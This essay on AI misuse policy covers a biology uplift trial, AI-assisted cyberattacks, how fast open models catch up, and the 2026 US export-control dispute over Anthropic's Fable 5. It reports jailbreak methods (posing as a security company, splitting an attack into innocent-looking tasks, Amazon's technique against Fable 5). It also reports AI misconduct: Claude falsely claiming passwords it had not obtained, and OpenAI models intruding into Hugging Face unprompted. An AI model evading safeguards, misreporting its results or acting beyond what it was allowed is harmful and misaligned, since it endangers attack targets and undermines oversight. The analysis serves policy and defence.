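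The main outcome was success at all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded at all three.

The AI group did better on several secondary measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

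The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason to give it less weight.

AI may still help novices despite the main result, which is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

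The models helped less than would be expected from their test scores. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems. But a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer, and the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Sundaram's point that much laboratory skill is tacit.

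The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because it provided a laboratory and materials and never required participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. But it probably understated the danger in other ways, because an attacker might have some training, more time and newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Developers have assessed newer models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Thezvi agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

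These models are closed, as were the ones in the trial. But AISI estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months, so models about as good as the closed models of mid-2025 were probably free to download by the spring of 2026.

### Cyberattacks with open and closed models

Cyberattacks are much more common than biological attacks, so there is more evidence about them. Investigators can sometimes tell that an attacker used AI, but identifying the model is harder. Which model it was matters because withholding weights does not stop an attacker who uses a hosted model.

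The best-documented case of misuse involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company, and split the attack into tasks that looked innocent. Even with this extra work, they apparently kept most of the labour saving. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

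Anthropic could investigate this campaign and close the accounts because it hosted the model. The published record therefore probably overrepresents misuse of closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that the company sees only misuse of its own models, and that capable attackers may choose open ones to escape monitoring. The same article reports that AI seems to have let unskilled attackers work at the level of far more capable ones.

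In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were using agentic frameworks, which are programs that let a language model plan an intrusion, run hacking tools and try again after a failure. Security testers had developed these programs to attack systems with the owner's permission.

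Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the officials attributed the low cost of the attacks to the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to company-hosted models. The officials did not say how much each of these two sources contributed. They saw nothing new in the weaknesses being attacked and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The frameworks also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes them easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier.

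*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) provides more specific evidence about open models. The security firm CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI. Its analyst Eric Loui said that even older models, such as the Chinese open-weight DeepSeek, become powerful in a good framework, and that their safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the AI only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

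Japan's figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches reportedly involved AI, but the total doesn't separate those from the rest. One break-in at a shared supplier could also produce many reports.

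On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure, government and police since at least October. Its notice is titled *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026), but the term does not mean that the attackers had superhuman systems. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order directs the agency to call AI "super intelligence". Skinner adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" such attacks.

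The FBI's notice is mainly about ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July. Attackers were using it by August, according to Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026). It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but this does not seem to have stopped its spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers. ARTEX is a program for directing models, not a model itself, but published model weights are just as hard to recall.

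| Evidence | How attackers got the AI |
|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Accounts on a closed model |
| Rise in attacks that the NCSC reported, 2026 | Open models and illegally resold access to closed ones, in unknown proportions |
| Groups that CrowdStrike tracks, 2026 | Older open models in at least some cases |
| Japanese breach reports, October 2026 | Unclear |
| FBI warning, December 2026 | Unclear, since the focus is on the framework |

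In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could find no successful use of open models for this kind of attack, but such uses are now known. We still don't know how much open models add, because an attacker without one might buy resold access to a closed model instead. Public evidence does not establish what share of attacks use open models or what share of those attackers would otherwise have used closed ones. If, for example, 60 of every 100 attacks used open models and half of those attackers would otherwise have switched to closed ones, withholding the open models would have prevented 30 attacks.

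Defenders also look less likely to keep their advantage. David Chismon, an NCSC official, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The autumn attacks mostly support the version of the dual-use argument that is about labour rather than knowledge. The attackers learned little from AI that a competent hacker didn't already know, but it worked quickly and cheaply, and it searched exhaustively for ways in.

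### Repairs and proofs

Defenders are also using AI to find many software flaws. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Martin (2026), who reports these figures in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks three weeks later, but those attackers were mostly using old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

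A machine-checked proof can show that software has no remaining flaws of at least one kind, which fixing flaws one at a time can't do. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are components that other programs reuse. Claude sometimes had to patch bugs first, according to the announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, whereas ordinary testing would try only some of those inputs.

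Proofs like these used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. If proofs become much easier to produce, defenders could gain a lasting advantage by removing whole classes of flaws instead of trying to find each flaw before attackers do. For now, proofs cover a tiny part of the world's software, and each covers only the property that somebody chose to state, so a program proven free of memory errors can still let the wrong person log in.

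Claude is a closed model, so the proofs are not evidence that defenders need open weights. Better models would also do little for organisations that fail to install patches they already have. These organisations seem to account for many of the autumn's victims, and in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, their problem is that the remedy exists but has not spread.

Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the brush. This may well be right about the internet as a whole, but it would be little help to a hospital that was among those damaged.

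### How long a restriction can help

Withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities from attackers only until someone releases an equivalent open model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

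AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. It also tested models on longer attacks in simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours. For each open model, AISI then looked for a closed model with similar results and compared their release dates.

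| Open model | Short tasks | 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and they contain no defenders. It had not yet tested Kimi K3, whose weights were released later that month.

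The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. For simple attacks on many poorly protected targets, the lower price may matter more than the open models being a few months behind.

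If the lag persists, a developer that withholds its weights can expect open models to match its model's cyber abilities in four to seven months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so open models would have matched it between August and November. Anthropic released a public model of the same class in June, so organisations outside its early-access programme would have had two to five months to use such a model before attackers could download one. But AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

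A company like Mozilla can repair its own browser in a few months, but not every hospital can replace its old computers in that time. In the worked release decision, restriction had a net benefit only if defenders made good use of the delay, and the short lag makes that harder. AISI tested only cyber abilities, so its finding provides little evidence about the lag in biology.

When progress is fast, even a short delay can keep a lot of capability from attackers. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Length is measured by how long the tasks take human experts. At that rate, models with a lead of four to seven months can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Faster progress would increase this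 advantage without giving defenders any more time to prepare.

On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC responded by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If open models follow four to seven months later, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability between about April and July 2027. Restricting the new models would not stop attackers from using the older ones they use now.

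### Extrapolating to more general systems

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of one. If publishing a model added a 2% chance of an attack each year, as in the worked release decision, the chance of seeing no such attack in two years would be 96%. Ruling out a 2% annual risk with the usual 95% confidence would take about 150 years without an attack, with no change in the models or defences during that time. A few years of data are much better evidence about ordinary cybercrime, because it is so common.

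The biology trial's results can't be assumed to hold for AGI either, because the trial tested a model that gave advice while a novice did the work. A more general system might plan the whole project, watch the novice through a camera and correct mistakes, or send the difficult steps to an automated laboratory. How much this helped would depend on whether it made the least reliable steps easier, as in the earlier 20-step example.

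In the cyberattacks, people still chose the targets and supervised the AI. The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A system that needed no supervision could let a small group attack far more targets at once. It could also install patches for organisations without security staff, which would address a weakness that current tools largely do not. Today's attacks don't show which effect would be larger.

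Almost none of this evidence concerns loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly leave AI takeover out of their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe concentrate on deliberate misuse, and the trial measured what people could do with a model's help. A count of attacks by people misusing AI would also leave out the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out without a criminal telling them to.

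## Whether restrictions on a general model can be enforced

A restriction keeps a model from attackers only if someone can enforce it. The United States has twice used export law to restrict general AI models. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most advanced ones on its export control list, but it dropped the restriction two days before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it restricted who could use two general models, then lifted that restriction within three weeks.

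### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration issued the first rule in its last week in office. The Federal Register's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes its subject as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Officials expected better models to increase several risks of misuse, by making it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and by supporting cyberattacks, military intelligence and mass surveillance.

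However, the rule did not test models for any of these abilities. The Commerce Department instead used training computation as a proxy for performance and controlled models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Sending the weights of such a model abroad required a licence, with exceptions that depended on the destination. American companies could send weights fairly freely to 18 allies, and to most other countries if the recipient kept them in a sufficiently secure facility. They could not send them to China, Russia, Iran or about twenty other countries.

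The rule also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained on chips under American control. Gibson Dunn doubted that Commerce could enforce this, since it was unclear how foreign developers would learn of the claim or whether they would submit to it.

Commerce exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since guarding a model does little good if anyone can download a better one. But the rule's reach then depended on developers Commerce did not control. If a Chinese company had published a model better than every American one, the rule would no longer have covered any American weights. An American developer could also escape the licence requirement by publishing its weights, the one kind of release nobody can reverse.

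In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

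A year later, though, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier also noted in mid-2026 that the rule had not been formally repealed. When Commerce next wanted to restrict a general model, it used a private letter rather than the rule.

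### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

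The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, that they had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to officials.

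The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. In that account, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

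Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It said the flaws were simple and already known, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any problems. In the company's tests, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Before the launch, outside testers, the US government and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

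If those tests are right, what Amazon found added almost no risk. They do not fully settle the dispute, because weaker models producing the same outputs does not rule out that the technique might have got something more out of Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, and the letter gave no details contradicting this. Commerce's AI testing centre later examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both the original and improved versions were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of this particular jailbreak, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

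Some critics suspected that the jailbreak was not the real reason. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which the R Street Institute, an American think tank, connects to the company's refusal to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out one company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

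The charge of selective treatment became somewhat weaker later that month. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But this was a request about a model OpenAI was still rolling out, whereas the government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw one that people were already using.

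### The lifting of the controls

Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 first. Reddie reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it. The letter removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Although this version had fewer safeguards, its users were few and already vetted, so Anthropic did not have to rely on the model to detect attackers.

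On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It did very little to hinder attackers, since weaker models could apparently do the same work.

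Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four things:

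- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The scale would have been useful on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first item, which measures marginal risk. A government with its own evidence might have scored it higher, but the two sides would have known what they disagreed about.

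### Enforcing a restriction on a hosted model

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can visit a warehouse and check the serial numbers on chips, but a user of a hosted model may have given only an email address. Users can hide their location with a virtual private network, and an American user can forward the model's answers to anyone.

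These are good reasons to doubt that a company can exclude people by nationality, but they do not show that a government cannot restrict a hosted model. Anthropic was able to shut off both models within hours because they ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. The enforcement was complete but very crude, since it also cut off Americans whom the order did not mention and defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair software.

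Anthropic could have applied a narrower order if it had known more about its customers. The partial lifting of the order worked this way, with a list of approved organisations. A list is practical for dozens or hundreds of organisations, but much less so for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Excluding foreigners is also a poor way to prevent misuse, since an American criminal could have used the models under the letter's terms. It makes more sense if the concern is use by a foreign intelligence service. It would do nothing about loss of control, because a model that acts against its developer's wishes is no safer when all its users are American.

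### Weights, outputs and access

Export law also applies only when something is exported. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security, the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never for anything this broad.

The choice of legal provisions was strange. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users from specified countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. The letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which seems to fit better.

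Even if Commerce may control the models, the controlled item could be the weights, the model's outputs, or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case for export controls because, as Rozenshtein points out, they are the technology itself. Giving them to a foreigner would probably count as an export. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

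Whether export controls cover a model's outputs is a harder question. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of what a model writes. If a model gave a foreign user the design of a controlled weapon part, the answer might be an export even though the model was not. A separate Just Security article argues that lawmakers have neglected outputs while debating chips and weights, although an adversary may not need the weights if it can get what it wants by asking the model. But a control on outputs would cover only certain answers, and nobody could know which ones until the model produced them. Commerce's letter named the two models but no particular outputs.

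That leaves access. For a foreign user inside the United States, Commerce would need roughly this argument:

1. The model contains technology that the export regulations cover.
2. Letting someone use the model releases that technology to them.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States.
4. So letting a foreign national use the model is an export.

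The third step is established law, known as the deemed export rule. The second step is the weak one. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but learns very little about the model's weights.

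For users abroad, the letter also relied on a ban on "sending or taking" the model out of the country. Applying that ban raises much the same difficulty, because the model stayed on its servers.

Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which a foreign company copies some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions, without seeing its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds this reply unconvincing because programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the deemed export rule excludes finished programs. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing a finished program a release, it is hard to see why it should make answering a question one.

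This seems right for ordinary users. It is less convincing for a customer who sends millions of questions designed to extract the model's abilities, but that would justify limiting such customers rather than all foreigners.

In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that legislators thought they needed a new law to cover remote use. The bill doesn't prove that, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that officials already have.

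Other legal routes also have problems. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce probably could not have used its control list, because the administration had abandoned the 2025 rule that put model weights on it. GAO, however, found that the rule is still in effect. Even so, enforcing it would not have helped much, because it restricted exporting weights, not answering prompts. Sanctions law does cover some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model or its answers.

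On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the letter. It argued, among other things, that the informational materials exception applied. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that set up a much gentler process, a voluntary review of covered frontier models lasting up to 30 days. Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered, and may work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get early access. According to the R Street Institute, the administration had planned a 90-day review but dropped it after industry leaders said it would slow them down relative to China.

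Under the order, the National Security Agency sets the threshold using classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", regardless of whether a model is general. A system that was bad at hacking would fall below it even if it could do almost every office job or was excellent at designing pathogens. The order also has no threshold for loss of control.

A cyber threshold may cover most leading general models. The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that strong hacking ability tends to come with strong programming ability, even when a developer does not train for hacking. But the threshold could miss a system that is dangerous in other ways.

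The Congressional Research Service compares this treatment of AI to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement under which countries control exports of dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors. It says gaps could arise if major developers decline to take part, if the government draws the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would also be an attractive target for spies.

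The R Street Institute argues that the June letter imposed the mandatory clearance that the order had ruled out. This is a fair political complaint, and companies could reasonably have felt misled, but it slightly overstates the legal case. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Officials therefore cannot use the order as a source of that power, but they keep the powers they have under other laws, and Commerce was relying on export law.

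### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to work out the details of the voluntary process. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published the result by mid-October. Outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal for safety, because the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

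Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system, although a developer can legally release a model without taking part. But after June, a developer that skipped the review would have to consider that it might receive a letter on a Friday afternoon. Lutnick described the settlement by saying the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. If companies think they need approval, the process will affect them much as a licence would.

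It would also lack some of the advantages of a licence. A licensing law would normally set out what a developer has to show, how long officials have to decide, and how to appeal. Anthropic said in June that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through such a process, and objected that the letter had none of these features. An informal system may be quicker to set up and easier to adapt, which helps when models improve every few months. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials refused a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

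The public text of the order does not treat open-weight models differently from closed ones. This omission is strange because early review is more valuable for a model that its developer cannot withdraw after release. An American developer could easily give officials 30 days with the weights before publishing them. But most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and they have little reason to volunteer their models to the National Security Agency.

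MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, wants the reviews to cover open-weight models anyway. He responds to the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. It is hard to dispute that criminals could still use weights that had already been published. But whether a ban could prevent publication depends on where the developer is. It could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model in the first place, which would leave no copies to spread.

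### Foreign developers

The day after Commerce's letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model it had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. An article on the legal site Lawfare calls these releases the market's reply to the letter, though the timing must have been largely a coincidence, since training a model takes longer than a day or two. The releases still illustrated the problem with enforcing restrictions. Anthropic's customers could not use Fable 5 that weekend, but anyone with enough chips could run a free model only a few months behind the American frontier, and Washington had no way to switch it off.

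In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) observed in September that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin proposes that the United States make developing safer open-weight models a national priority, so that people do not have to rely on China's. This could give ordinary users a better choice, but it would do little about attackers, who can choose whichever model helps them most and remove its safeguards.

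The US government has considered putting pressure on the developers themselves. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence. The aim was to protect investment in American models. A listing could cut a developer off from American chips and services and so slow down its next model, but it would not remove copies of its last model that people had already downloaded.

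### Weights as speech

A law against publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

The closest precedent comes from the dispute over encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. This reasoning applies less naturally to model weights, which are long lists of numbers that no one wrote and almost no one can read, and which people publish mainly so that others can run the model. However, researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and a court might be reluctant to let officials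 decide which files people may publish.

Even if weights are speech, the government could probably restrict some of them, as it restricts some other information that is very dangerous to publish. It would need a much better justification than for restricting a machine part. Vagle's suggestion of published criteria, deadlines and quick access to a judge is sensible whichever way the courts decide, because it would also address much of the criticism of the June letter.

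The free-speech objection is strongest against a ban on publication and weaker against an order to stop offering a hosted service, though the lawsuit over Fable 5 shows that people will raise a similar objection to such orders.

### Where export controls could still work

Controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods, according to Sherman in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (2026). Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, is a little more hopeful in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). He accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

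Chips are the most obvious place to enforce restrictions, because only a few companies make them and developers need thousands to train a leading model. When Commerce abandoned the 2025 rule, it kept its controls on chips and issued new guidance about the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models. Such controls can delay future open-weight models but do little to restrict existing ones, particularly since, as Hedlin notes, some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

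Controls can also protect weights that a developer has not published. A company can refuse to send them to a foreign data centre with poor security, and a licence requirement can require it to refuse. This was the most sensible part of the 2025 rule, because a theft or a careless transfer could do as much damage as a deliberate release.

A third possibility is to regulate hosting. The largest open-weight models need specialised hardware, so many people run them through a cloud company instead of at home. A government could require cloud companies to check customers who want to run a dangerous model at scale. This would have little effect on a state with its own data centres, but it might prevent a small criminal group from running thousands of copies, which is the main risk in the labour version of the dual-use argument.

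All of these measures make attacks slower or more expensive but don't prevent them. Some supporters of restriction want more than this, but most export controls have the same limit, and a delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it.

### China's position

The Chinese government could restrict Chinese open-weight models much more effectively than the US government can, because it has authority over the developers before they publish. So far it has mostly let them publish.

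Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness and security for open models. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many people took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster disagrees because Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese policy has long insisted on both openness and security. For example, the country's 2023 regulation on generative AI gives equal emphasis to development and security.

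A week after the speech, Uren reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If it imposed them, the supply of new open models could shrink considerably, and a restriction on American models would protect people for longer. But China would be acting for its own reasons, and might keep the models from foreigners while letting its own companies and army use them.

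After the leaders of the United States and China met in Washington in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments have not announced any agreement about open weights.

### Triggers in Congress and the EU

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would replace improvised letters with a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that each would create the regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

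The proposals would impose requirements on developers at different stages. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its main power is to block a model that the government considers dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would apply earliest, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways.

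The European Union's AI Act already regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers must document these models. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless they pose a systemic risk.

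| Measure | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025, not enforced | At least 10²⁶ training operations and unpublished weights, unless a better open model exists | A licence to export the weights |
| Commerce's letter of June 2026, since lifted | Being one of two named models | A licence to give foreign nationals access |
| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber ability, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days of early government access |
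| FRONTIER Act, proposed | The government's judgement that a model is dangerous | Power to block the model |
| MONITOR Act, proposed | The planned release of an advanced model | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, proposed | Frontier development, before any release | Evaluators inside the company and possible limits on capability growth |
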